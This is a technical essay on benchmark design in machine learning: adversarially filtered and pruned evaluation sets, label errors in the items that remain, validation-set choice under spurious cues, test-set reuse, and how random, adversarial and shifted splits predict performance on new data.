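Filtering only the test set creates a shifted split. In the example with 1,000 claims, a random test set contains 36 false claims and 4 true ones with the phrase, and a training set with the other 80% of the claims contains 144 false and 16 true. If a filter deletes the 36 predictable test claims, a model that learned to associate the phrase with false claims gets the remaining four wrong, while one that labels every claim with the phrase true gets them right. The Hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI have the same weakness.

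In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted AFLite to filter evaluation items. They ran the usual procedure on the training set and, in each round, applied the same classifiers to the evaluation items. Unlike the original procedure, this keeps the evaluation items out of the classifiers' training data. But their version also deletes every evaluation item that reaches the threshold, without the per-round limit that prevents overshooting in the original algorithm. With most adversaries, this removed more than half of the evaluation items in the first round.

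### Eighteen adversaries

Phang and colleagues used 18 pretrained models as adversaries, from a small BERT-like model that scored 60.2% on MNLI to a version of DeBERTa that scored 90.8%. They then tested all 18 models on every filtered evaluation set, with each model fine-tuned separately on the full training set.

Stronger adversaries produced harder sets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI items, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary (guessing gives about 33%). The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. On SNLI and MNLI, strong filters changed it a lot. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, two multiple-choice tests of common sense, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

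Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of the unstable rankings. Filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models. Alternatively, the instability may be expected, because the remaining items are so hard that models come close to guessing and chance reorders the ranking. The second interpretation is plausible for MNLI, where scores after the strongest filters lie between 35% and 45%. If 1,000 items remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, while 18 models spread over 10 points are only 0.6 points apart on average.

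Chance does not explain all the changes in rank, however. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the one being tested, all but the weakest models fell several places, and none rose. Chance alone would have moved some of them up, especially those in the lower half. A filter therefore penalises the model it uses more than other models. The same seems to happen when people write items to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-large scored well below chance accuracy on the two rounds of ANLI that annotators had written against it, while most other models scored close to chance accuracy.

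A designer can separate chance from bias by splitting the evaluation set in half and filtering both halves with the same adversary. If the models rank differently on the two halves, the filtered set is too small or too hard to compare them. If the rankings match across the halves but differ on a set filtered by another adversary, the choice of adversary is affecting the result.

The filters also selected items with doubtful labels. Five annotators had labelled each MNLI evaluation item, and the designers kept only items on which at least three agreed. Average agreement was 88.5% across the whole set, 90.6% among the items the strongest adversary removed in its first round, and 73.2% among those it left. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more annotations for such items and scoring models on how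 well they predict the spread of human answers, because accuracy against a single label counts a reasonable minority answer as a mistake.

### Pruning VSI-Bench

Unlike AFLite, the Test-set Stress-Test sees only the text of each question. Brown and colleagues turned it into a filter called Iterative Bias Pruning:

1. Compute a bias score for every question with cross-validation.
2. Stop if no score exceeds a chosen threshold.
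3. Delete a batch of the questions with the highest scores.
4. Repeat until the number of deleted questions reaches a limit set in advance.

They also pruned VSI-Bench with handwritten filters based on answer statistics for each type of question. For example, they deleted size questions about objects close to the average size for their category. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%), leaving VSI-Bench-Debiased.

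To test it, they used the video model that they had fine-tuned on similar questions. Its score without the video fell from 44.7 on the full benchmark to 32.0 on the pruned one, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. For comparison, Brown and colleagues deleted equally many questions at random, and did the same for versions that they had pruned automatically:

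| How the questions were removed | Questions left | Gap | Gap after random removal at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 5,130 | 12.4 | – |
| Automatically, the worst 1,000 | 4,130 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Automatically, the same fraction of each question type | 2,360 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Automatically, as many of each type as the hand-written filters removed | 2,362 | 14.5 and 14.7 | 12.4 |
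| Hand-written filters | 2,362 | 16.7 | 12.4 |

Random removal shows the effect of shrinking the benchmark alone. Without that comparison, a reader could take the 14.1 for an improvement of 1.7 points over the full benchmark, and the 12.4 in the second row for a failure without knowing its size. Measured against random removal, the differences are 1.9 and 0.2 points. Removing the worst 1,000 questions lowered the average bias score of the remaining questions but hardly changed the video model's gap, so a designer should judge a filter by its effect on a model that was not used in the filtering.

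A wider gap is not enough evidence on its own. If answers are simply right or wrong, the gap is

(questions right only with the video − questions right only without it) ÷ all questions.

Deleting questions that the model answers correctly with or without the video widens the gap between its two scores, because the same difference in correct answers is divided by a smaller total. Deleting questions that the model always gets wrong has the same effect. The score without the video distinguishes the two cases, since it falls when the deleted questions are ones the model got right and rises when they are ones it got wrong. Brown and colleagues therefore treat the drop in that score from 44.7 to 32.0 as their main result. The wider gap is also less consistent across the seven models. It grew by 6.8 and 4.3 points for the two with the highest scores without video, and changed by between −0.5 and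 2.2 points for the other five.

Pruning also discards useful questions. The fine-tuned model scored about 64 on the deleted questions with the video and about 56 without it (inferred from the other scores), so the video still helped on them. Pruning also left part of the shortcut in place. Fine-tuning raised the score without the video by 11.7 points on the pruned set, compared with 18.8 on the full benchmark.

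Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, but they recommend running it on any later version, with all questions about a scene kept in the same fold. Pruning can also create new cues. For example, if a filter removes the questions about dishwashers of ordinary size, a model could learn that the answer is rarely near the average.

The hand-written filters also changed what the benchmark tests. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Easy direction questions therefore grew from 4% of the benchmark to 9%, while medium ones shrank from 7% to 2%. A designer should report this mix and give scores for each type of question, or delete the same fraction of every type. Deleting equal fractions still widened the gap to 14.1, so the changed mix cannot be the only reason pruning works.

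As a control, Brown and colleagues pruned MMMU, in which the stress test had found few learnable patterns. They ranked its 847 multiple-choice questions by how much training on the other folds had improved the score, and deleted the top 100. A vision-language model's gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random deletions of the same size. This would be expected if MMMU has few such patterns, but the control is weak because the same model's gap also hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased. The gap might therefore not have responded to successful pruning of MMMU either.

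### Using several adversaries without deleting lucky guesses

The questions removed depend on which model is used as the adversary. Brown and colleagues used a language model and a random forest to select 200 questions each from VSI-Bench, and only about 19 questions were on both lists, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Part of the difference between the lists may come from the ranking method, since they ranked questions by the language model's improvement from training but by the forest's raw score. A benchmark pruned with one adversary may therefore still be easy for another.

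Using several adversaries reduces this dependence, but the rule for combining them matters. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) deletes every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in each of three benchmarks.

Many of those correct answers could have been lucky. *DatBench* (2026), a cleaned collection of 33 vision datasets, gives the probability that at least one of M models guesses a question with N options correctly:

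1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

Two of Asadi and colleagues' benchmarks have five options per question, so if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, and those questions would be deleted. With four options and the 27 models in *DatBench*, the figure is 99.96%. *DatBench* therefore deletes a question after a single correct answer only if the answer is open-ended and hard to guess. For multiple-choice questions, it requires more models to answer correctly. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) averages the scores that models get without seeing the image and deletes a question if the average is at least two-thirds. This rule and a filter that removes questions every model gets right together removed 30% of 386,324 items from 43 benchmarks.

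Deleting every question that any model guesses correctly can also reverse a cue. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, applied this rule to questions about traffic accidents and then tested a model not used in the filtering. Without the video, its score fell from 45.7% on the MM-AU benchmark, where chance is 20%, to about 15% on the filtered questions. The remaining cues mostly pointed to wrong answers, as in a reversed test set. It is therefore useful to test the filtered questions on a model left out of the filtering, whose score on the partial input should be close to chance.

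Asadi and colleagues report that the ranking of their three models changed after filtering on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on both, and their filtered scores differed by 1.1 and 2.0 points. Only 428 and 514 questions remained, which gives each score a standard error of about 2 points, so the swaps could be due to chance. They do not report a comparison with random removal, which would have shown how often such swaps occur in a benchmark of that size. They warn that the filtered scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

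Phang and colleagues expect that combining adversaries would spread the penalty more fairly. Combining them would not fix doubtful labels, because every adversary they tried left items with below-average agreement.

### Checking the labels of what remains

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measures this problem most clearly, using ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark. Researchers have relabelled all 50,000 of its validation images, so the wrong labels that a filter leaves behind can be counted. By one of these relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong overall, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images where all 66 of Guo's classifiers disagreed with the original label.

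The relation is

share of wrong labels after filtering = share before × (share of mislabelled images that survive ÷ share of all images that survive).

This filter keeps 3.8% of all images, including about 21% of the mislabelled ones but under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of images kept, the share of wrong labels among them grew by a factor of about 1.4.

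Filters that target shortcuts have a similar effect. VQA-CE keeps the questions from VQA v2 that simple shortcut rules answer incorrectly. Guo calls an answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten annotators gave it. In VQA-CE, 40% of the answers are disputed, compared with 19% in VQA v2.

A filtered set is still hard after its labels are checked. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 classifiers had misclassified and kept the 444 that, according to two independent relabellings, show the labelled object and nothing else from ImageNet's classes. Other classifiers got 22% of the 5,735 right and 44% of the 444. The drawback is that few images pass both the filter and the check.

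Wrong labels seem to distort scores more than rankings. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that a strong classifier had misclassified, and about a third of its ImageNet images have no correct label. When Guo scored 103 models against corrected labels, the top ten moved by at most two places. Filtering also doesn't always increase the share of wrong labels. In a sample from ImageNet-A, one annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the images that could be decided, about the same as in ImageNet. People had selected clear images after the filtering, which probably helped.

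Having a language model check the labels is cheaper but less reliable. *DatBench* collects the questions that all of its models fail and uses GPT-5.2 to check whether each one is ambiguous, mislabelled or too blurred to answer. It removed 42% of the spatial reasoning questions this way, mostly because of low image resolution. Guo used two AI judges and counted a label as wrong only if both marked it wrong. The judges found about two-thirds of the wrong labels on filtered ImageNet images, but on ImageNet-A they found only one of the 14 or so that the human annotator had found. A designer who relies on AI judges should first test them on a hand-checked sample of the same filtered items.

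## Choosing the validation set on which models are tuned

Even with a carefully built test set, developers still choose which model to run on it. They train a model with many settings, save checkpoints along the way and keep the version with the highest validation score. Their choice therefore depends on how the cue correlates with the label in the validation set.

With two labels, a model can follow the cue, invert it or do the task without it. If the cue gives the right answer on a share q of the validation items, following it scores q and inverting it scores 1 − q. A model that does the task without the cue, with accuracy a, scores highest only if q lies between 1 − a and a. Developers will therefore choose a model that follows the cue if the validation set shares a strong cue with the training set, and one that inverts it if the cue is reversed in the validation set. Real models mix these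 strategies, but developers have the same incentives.

### Validation data that share the training cue

*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) planted cues in real breast MRI scans. The task is to identify which image slices contain a tumour. In one version, all the tumour slices used for training and validation come from 1.5-tesla scanners and all the tumour-free ones from 3-tesla scanners, so q is 100%. The test slices come from randomly chosen patients. Won and colleagues trained two networks with 36 combinations of optimiser, learning rate and weight decay, and kept the model with the highest validation accuracy.

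| Cue shared by training and validation | ResNet-50: validation / test | ViT-B/16: validation / test |
|---|---|---|
| None planted | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.81 |
| Patient's ethnicity | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.71 |
| Menopause status | 0.85 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Scanner's field strength | 0.99 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| Image upright or upside down | 1.00 / 0.52 | 1.00 / 0.52 |

The models with the best validation scores did little better than chance on the test. Keeping each patient on one side of the split did not help, because the cue came from the scanner or the image file. For the last two cues, Won and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with different patients. Validation accuracy reached about 100% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) each time, so it can hardly have helped to choose between settings. A better validation set would have revealed the failure,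 but it might not have led to a better model. The training data contained no cue-conflicting images, so perhaps none of the 36 combinations produced a model that had learned to detect tumours.

Better models did exist in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, July 2026). Chou and Hoang trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. In the most skewed version, a shortcut that checks only the largest number gives the right answer for 90% of the training items. They tracked accuracy on two held-out sets of 2,048 items each, one where the shortcut is always right and one where it is always wrong.

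One-layer networks got nearly all the cue-consistent items right and almost none of the cue-conflicting ones, and this changed in only a few cases. Two-layer networks started the same way, but in 23 of 30 runs of the larger two-layer network, accuracy on the cue-conflicting items later rose to 100%, sometimes after more than 10,000 epochs. Accuracy on the cue-consistent items was near-perfect before and after the change, so a developer who watched only that set would have had no reason to keep training.

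An ordinary random validation set would have worked better here. The cue would have given the right answer on 90% of its examples, so the score would have risen from about 90% to 100% when the network learned the task. This agrees with the rule above, since a model that can get everything right beats the shortcut at any q below 100%. Same-distribution validation is most misleading when the cue is more reliable than the best available model.

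Chou and Hoang's success rates also depend on how checkpoints are chosen. They logged accuracy every 100 epochs and count a run as a success if it got every cue-conflicting item right at any of those points. With a stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs met this standard, but 15 of those later fell back to near-shortcut performance. The success rate is therefore 70% if cue-conflicting items can be used to pick checkpoints. If the solution has to last, it is 20%.

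### Tuning on the shifted test set

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* shows what the habit of tuning on VQA-CP's test set does to a single setting, the weight of the random-image penalty. Teney and colleagues scored the standard network without the penalty and with two different weights:

| Penalty weight | Test, all questions | Test, "other" questions | Held-back training questions | Retrained on VQA v2 |
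|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.82 | 43.95 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| 5 | 51.15 | 45.99 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
| 12 | 55.37 | 44.20 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

A developer who tunes on the overall test score will choose a penalty weight of 12. But raising the weight from 5 to 12 lowers the score on "other" questions, so the overall gain of 4.2 points comes entirely from yes/no and number questions, where guessing the opposite of the usual answer raises the score. Tuning on the "other" questions gives a weight of 5, which Teney and colleagues consider a plausible compromise. Tuning on the held-back questions gives a weight of 0, which means not using the penalty.

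The held-back questions are a fair check on how much accuracy a method loses when the shortcut still works. They are a poor way to tune a method meant to weaken the shortcut, because any setting that weakens it will tend to lose points on them. Some researchers have nevertheless found such questions good enough for tuning or for deciding when to stop training. This is possible if a method has settings that differ in quality but not much in how far they suppress the shortcut.

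### Whether developers may see the shift

Kervadec and colleagues responded to the problems with VQA-CP by giving GQA-OOD a shifted validation set, with 33,882 common and 17,163 rare questions. Developers can use it to check their settings on rare answers without using the test set. Si and colleagues object that in real applications, developers know nothing about the shifted distribution before the model encounters it. They therefore gave VQA-VS a validation set with the same distribution as the training set, and argue that this should be standard.

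They also measured how much the choice matters. SSL is a debiasing method that adds an auxiliary task to balance the training data. The table gives average accuracy on the nine sets of rare questions, over four training runs:

| Model | Selected on the rare test questions | Selected on rare validation questions | Selected on the whole validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 47.08 | 46.96 | 46.80 |
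| UpDn with SSL | 47.32 | 47.22 | 45.62 |
| LXMERT | 53.97 | 53.88 | 53.88 |

SSL scores 0.26 points higher than UpDn when both are selected on rare validation questions, but 1.18 points lower when both are selected on the same-distribution set. Whether SSL beats UpDn therefore depends on the selection rule, although neither difference is large. The rule hardly affects the two models without debiasing.

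Tuning on the test set probably explains only part of SSL's success on VQA-CP, although Si and colleagues conclude that it was the cause. SSL beat UpDn by 16.0 points on VQA-CP v2, while the selection rule changes SSL's score on VQA-VS by at most 1.7 points. Selection may matter more on VQA-CP, though, because tuning there can also push a method towards inverting the cue.

Si and colleagues made their rare validation sets by picking out the rare questions from the ordinary validation set. Any developer who has read how the benchmark works could do the same, so the shift is not really secret. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem, and differ in whether the rules allow developers to give those questions extra weight.

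Models can be tuned on a validation set from the training distribution or on a shifted one, and the right choice depends on the claim being tested. A hospital that is about to buy new scanners can collect a few images from them and tune on those, which a shifted validation set imitates. A company that releases a model to unknown users can't do this, so tuning on a set from the training distribution gives a better idea of how its model will perform. A benchmark that provides both sets can report a method's score with each, which also shows how much the method depends on knowing the shift.

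### Reweighting a same-distribution validation set

A designer who knows the cue can make an ordinary validation set behave like a balanced one by giving each item the weight

w = share of its cue-and-label combination in a balanced set ÷ share of that combination in the validation set.

The random sample of 200 claims from the first section can serve as a validation set. It has 36 false and 4 true claims with the give-away phrase, and 64 false and 96 true claims without it. The shortcut gets 66% of them right, so it would score higher than a model that uses the evidence and gets 60% of each kind of claim right. A balanced set would have 20, 20, 80 and 80 claims of the four kinds, in that order, so the claims are weighted by 0.56, 5, 1.25 and 0.83. With these weights, the shortcut's score drops to 50% and the other model's stays at 60%, so the model that uses the evidence ranks first.

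This is a form of importance-weighted cross-validation, a method from 2007. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), the method gives an asymptotically unbiased estimate of the error on the shifted data, provided that only the mix of inputs changes. That condition holds in the example if the evidence determines every label. The method fails if the validation set is missing a combination, so no weights could have corrected SpurBreast's validation set, which had no tumours from 3-tesla scanners.

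Reweighting also makes the score noisier, because each of the four true claims with the phrase now moves it by 2.5 points instead of 0.5. With a stronger cue and less data, selection can depend mostly on luck. Suppose a validation set contains only two cue-conflicting items, and 20 settings all produce models that get such items right 30% of the time. The chance that a given model gets both right is 9%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 85% if their errors are independent. The developer would then pick a model that scores perfectly on the cue-conflicting items but is no better than the rest.

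In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared methods for correcting image classifiers. They deliberately used small datasets with a very strong cue and kept the cue in the validation set, which left so few images that conflicted with the cue that tuning became unreliable. They point out that the papers introducing such methods often validate on data with plenty of these images, which makes tuning easier than it would be in practice.

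*ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports a similar effect of sample size. It compares tuning on a model's average loss over all items with tuning on its loss for the worst-performing group. With 26,000 training points per run, tuning on the worst group improved that group's results. With 260, it was unreliable and could leave the group with worse results than tuning on the average did. The paper recommends tuning on the measure that matters for the application if there is enough validation data, and on the average otherwise. Tuning on the average is a concern when the cue is strong, because relying on the shortcut lowers the average loss.

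Reweighting and worst-group tuning also require someone to label the cue in every validation item. Some debiasing methods are described as needing no such labels, but often this is true only of training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares methods that train with and without the labels, and selects each method's best checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, which requires them. This treats the methods equally, but a user without labels could not have chosen those checkpoints.

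### Selecting a model for an unknown shift

Research on domain generalisation deals with shifts that nobody has described in advance. A model trains on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and is then tested on another one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways of choosing its settings:

- **Training-domain validation.** Hold back some items from every training domain and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
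- **Leave-one-domain-out.** For each setting, train once without each training domain and test on the missing one. Choose the setting with the best average and retrain on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and test domains are draws from one larger population of domains.
- **Test-domain validation.** Choose the model on items from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark.

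They tested nine training methods on seven image datasets, trying 20 random settings per method, and trained 45,900 networks in all. One of the datasets, Colored MNIST, has a planted cue: the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) is a method designed to ignore such unstable links. The table compares it with ordinary training:

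| Selection rule | Ordinary training, average of seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | IRM's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 | −0.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 | +2.1 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 | +11.7 |

IRM is clearly better than ordinary training on Colored MNIST only if developers may tune on the test domain. Comparing IRM tuned on the test domain with ordinary training tuned on the training domains would inflate the gain to 18.2 points, 6.5 of which come from tuning the baseline differently. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. Across all seven datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the tuning rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report the same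 for fourteen methods in the published version.

Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than holding back items from the training domains, even though it seems closest to the real problem. Most of the deficit comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ordinary training averages 69.5 with training-domain validation and 68.7 with leave-one-domain-out, so the gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. *OoD-Bench* (2021) suggests this is because Colored MNIST has only two training domains, so leaving one out removes a large part of the training data.

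*OoD-Bench* instead uses a validation set that follows neither the training distribution nor the test distribution. This assumes that a model that performs well under one shift will perform well under another. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with natural shifts, takes the same approach. For example, its wildlife photographs for training, validation and testing come from three separate sets of cameras. Baseline models selected on the shifted validation sets scored at least as high on the test sets as those selected on validation data from the training distribution. This disagrees with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's result, possibly because the *WILDS* datasets have many more domains, which are also more alike.

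The approach can still fail when the validation shift is a poor guide to the test shift. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) found only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on the wildlife photographs. It also found that some cameras are strongly associated with particular labels, so a new set of cameras brings new cues. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) cites studies in which accuracy on same-distribution and shifted data rose together, and others in which the two were unrelated or moved in opposite directions.

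A designer could apply the same idea to known cues. With VQA-VS, developers could tune on questions whose answers are rare for their keyword and report results on questions whose answers are rare for the main object in the image. The benchmark's nine sets overlap, so the designer would have to remove questions that fall in both of these sets. A method that only inverts the keyword cue should then gain little on the test questions.

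A recent attempt to do better with the training domains alone had little success. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a selection rule on two image datasets and then froze it:

1. Score 64 settings by training-domain validation and keep the best 16.
2. For each of the 16, leave out one training domain at a time and measure accuracy on it.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average accuracy minus the standard deviation across domains, so that uneven performance counts against it.

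Zaveri then tried the rule on two new datasets with 14 test domains in total. Compared with training-domain validation alone, the rule gained 0.10 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96. It did better on five domains and worse on nine. All 14 settings it chose had looked more robust on the training domains than the settings they replaced.

On the development datasets, where Zaveri measured the test accuracy of all 64 settings, training-domain validation chose settings that averaged only 0.9 points below the best, so a better selection method could have gained little. The shifts in these datasets mostly change how the images look and leave the relation between image and label intact. Validating on the training distribution seems adequate for such shifts, but the results from SpurBreast and Colored MNIST show that it is inadequate when a strong cue stops predicting the label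 or its correlation with the label reverses.

### Using one test set many times

Tuning on a test set inflates scores in two ways, one of which is luck. On a test set of 1,000 items, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If a team tries 20 equally good settings, the top score will be about 2.7 points too high on average, or less if the models make the same mistakes. This effect shrinks as the test set grows. VQA-CP v2 has roughly 220,000 test questions, so luck would add only about 0.2 points.

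Tuning on the test set can also fit a model to the shift, which a larger test set does not prevent. The penalty raised the VQA-CP score by 16.6 points, almost none of which can be luck. Teney and colleagues argue that shifted splits make reusing a test set more dangerous, because the settings that suit the test set can differ so much from those that suit the training data. The finding that model rankings survive years of test-set reuse may therefore not extend to shifted benchmarks.

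Organisers can hide the test labels and limit the number of submissions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly limited their oracle, allowing each method 20 queries to the test domain, one per setting, and not letting it use them to decide when to stop training. They also mention adding random noise to each reported score, so that developers learn less from every query. These measures make it less likely that a method scores well by luck, but they protect much less against fitting a known shift, since three submissions are enough to discover that a penalty weight of 12 beats 5 and 0.

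A second test set with a different shift can reveal the problem, as VQA-VS did for the debiasing method LMH. But the second set has to stay out of development, and Zaveri's November 2026 study shows how quickly developers can start using it.

After the disappointing result, Zaveri looked at where the chosen settings had ranked in training-domain validation. Those ranked second to eighth had won on five domains and lost on three, while those ranked ninth to sixteenth had lost on all six. Keeping the best eight settings instead of the best 16 might therefore work better. Zaveri does not claim that it would, because the idea came from the datasets meant to test it, and only new ones could confirm it.

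A further analysis by Zaveri supports that caution. For each of the four datasets, Zaveri used the other three to choose the best of ten selection rules, including plain training-domain validation, and then applied that rule to the held-out dataset. Compared with training-domain validation, the chosen rules scored 0.2 points higher on two of the held-out datasets and 0.3 and 1.9 points lower on the others. A designer who expects several rounds of development therefore needs to reserve several test sets, ideally with different shifts, and release a new one only after developers have fixed both the method and how they choose its settings.

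## Working out what a gain measures

The same change to a model can count as a loss on one split and a large gain on another. What decides this is how often the cue gives the right answer in the test set. Let w be the share of cue-consistent items, a the model's accuracy on them, and b its accuracy on the cue-conflicting items. Then

score = w·a + (1 − w)·b.

Of three hypothetical models, A relies heavily on the cue, B relies on it less, and C usually gives the opposite of the answer the cue suggests.

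| Model | a | b | Score at w = 0.9 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.905 | 0.725 | 0.545 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.862 | 0.790 | 0.718 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.500 | 0.820 |

Replacing A with B loses 7 points on cue-consistent items and gains 20 on cue-conflicting ones. The net change is a loss of 4.3 points on a random split with w = 0.9, a gain of 6.5 on a balanced set, and a gain of 17.3 on a reversed set. The two models tie when 0.07w = 0.20(1 − w), or w ≈ 0.74.

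At w = 0.9, a point of accuracy on cue-consistent items counts nine times as much as a point on cue-conflicting items, so a random split with a strong cue mostly rewards following the cue. A balanced set counts both equally. A reversed set mostly rewards accuracy on cue-conflicting items, which C achieves without doing the task. C scores higher than A when w is below 0.32, and higher than B when w is below 0.20.

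A reader who sees only C's reversed score of 0.82 can't tell how C got it, because every pair of accuracies with 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.82 gives the same score. An improved version of B, with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.813, would also score 0.82.

A second score for the same trained model, on a set with a different mix, is enough to tell them apart. If the model scores s₁ at w₁ and s₂ at w₂, then

a = [(1 − w₂)s₁ − (1 − w₁)s₂] ÷ (w₁ − w₂)

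b = (w₁s₂ − w₂s₁) ÷ (w₁ − w₂).

From C's scores of 0.18 and 0.82, the calculation recovers 0.10 and 0.90. It works well only if the two mixes are very different. If w is 0.6 in one set and 0.5 in the other, a equals 5s₁ − 4s₂, so an error of one point in each score can shift a by as much as nine points. The calculation also assumes that the sets differ only in their mix, and it fails if researchers retrained the model between the two tests, as most did when they compared VQA-CP with VQA v2.

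Reporting a and b directly is simpler. Whatever w is, a change that raises both is a gain and one that lowers both is a loss. The debiasing method LMH, for example, did well on VQA-CP, but Kervadec and colleagues found that a version of it lowered accuracy on both the common and the rare answers in GQA-OOD, which is a loss at any w. If one accuracy rises and the other falls, whether the change is a gain depends on w, so we can't simply add up what BERT gained and lost on two FEVER test sets after re-weighting.

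Most benchmarks also contain items without the cue, which add a third term to the formula. In the random test set of 200 claims from the first section, 36 claims agree with the cue, 4 conflict with it and 160 lack the phrase. A model that got all four conflicting claims right instead of all four wrong would gain only 2 points overall.

### Which split best predicts performance on new data

A test score predicts performance on new data well if the new data has about the same w and the model's a and b carry over to it. A random split ensures this only for data collected in the same way as the benchmark. Researchers in language processing have disagreed about how serious this limitation is.

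In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) argued for random splits instead of the standard split, a single fixed division of a dataset that a whole field uses for years. Their concern was that researchers may gradually fit their methods to the quirks of that split. They retrained six programs that label each word of a *Wall Street Journal* article as a noun, verb and so on. On the standard split, they reproduced the published ranking, and every difference was statistically significant.

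Gorman and Bedrick then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits. Most of the ranking held, but the Stanford tagger, which had been 0.13 points ahead of the LAPOS tagger, was significantly better on only one of the 20. On a re-annotated version of the data, it was never significantly better and scored lower on 14 of the 20 splits. They applied a strict correction for running many tests, which makes significance harder to reach, but the correction doesn't affect the 14 lower scores.

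Accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one, which Gorman and Bedrick attribute to splitting the data by sentence. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training article but only once in the test set, whereas random assignment would spread that article's sentences over both. Their random splits therefore let taggers use article-specific cues from training on the test set, which a split grouped by article would have prevented. In a follow-up, Szymański and Gorman (2020) used cross-validation on several datasets to estimate the probability that one tagger is better than another, or that the two are practically equivalent.

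Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argued that random splits overestimate performance on new data. For seven language tasks, they found new data from the same kind of source as the benchmark, such as articles from another news agency or tweets from the day after the training tweets. They compared results on this data with results from three ways of splitting the original benchmark. The first split was random, and the second put about the longest tenth of the sentences in the test set. The third was adversarial, meaning that it aimed to make the test set as different as possible from the training set. They approximated this by picking an item at random and using its nearest neighbours as the test set.

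| Task | Random split | Long sentences | Adversarial split | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Probing BERT: which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Probing BERT: whether two words are swapped | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
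| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Estimating translation quality (error, lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

Except in the last row, the figures are the share of a simple baseline's errors that the model avoids. The random split was too optimistic on all seven tasks, the long-sentence split on five and the adversarial split on four. On average, the random split missed the result on new data by 0.13, the long-sentence split by 0.10 and the adversarial split by 0.08. (Søgaard and colleagues report squared differences instead. Their figure of 0.179 for standard splits is much larger than the others, but it seems to be an average of unsquared differences. The squared figure would be about 0.05.)

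Most of the adversarial split's advantage comes from the two tasks that probe BERT. On the other five, its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.06 for the random split. The adversarial split can also be far too pessimistic, as it was for emojis, where it made the model look worse than guessing.

The ranking of models can change too. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one layer from their part-of-speech tagger, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on the random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new articles. A simple classifier could tell the new articles from the benchmark's development set 69% of the time, only slightly more often than it could tell the benchmark's own development and test sets apart (64%). Søgaard and colleagues acknowledge that different annotators may explain part of the tagging result.

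The two papers answer different questions. Repeating a random split shows whether a small lead holds in another draw from the same collection, but not how well a model will do outside that collection.

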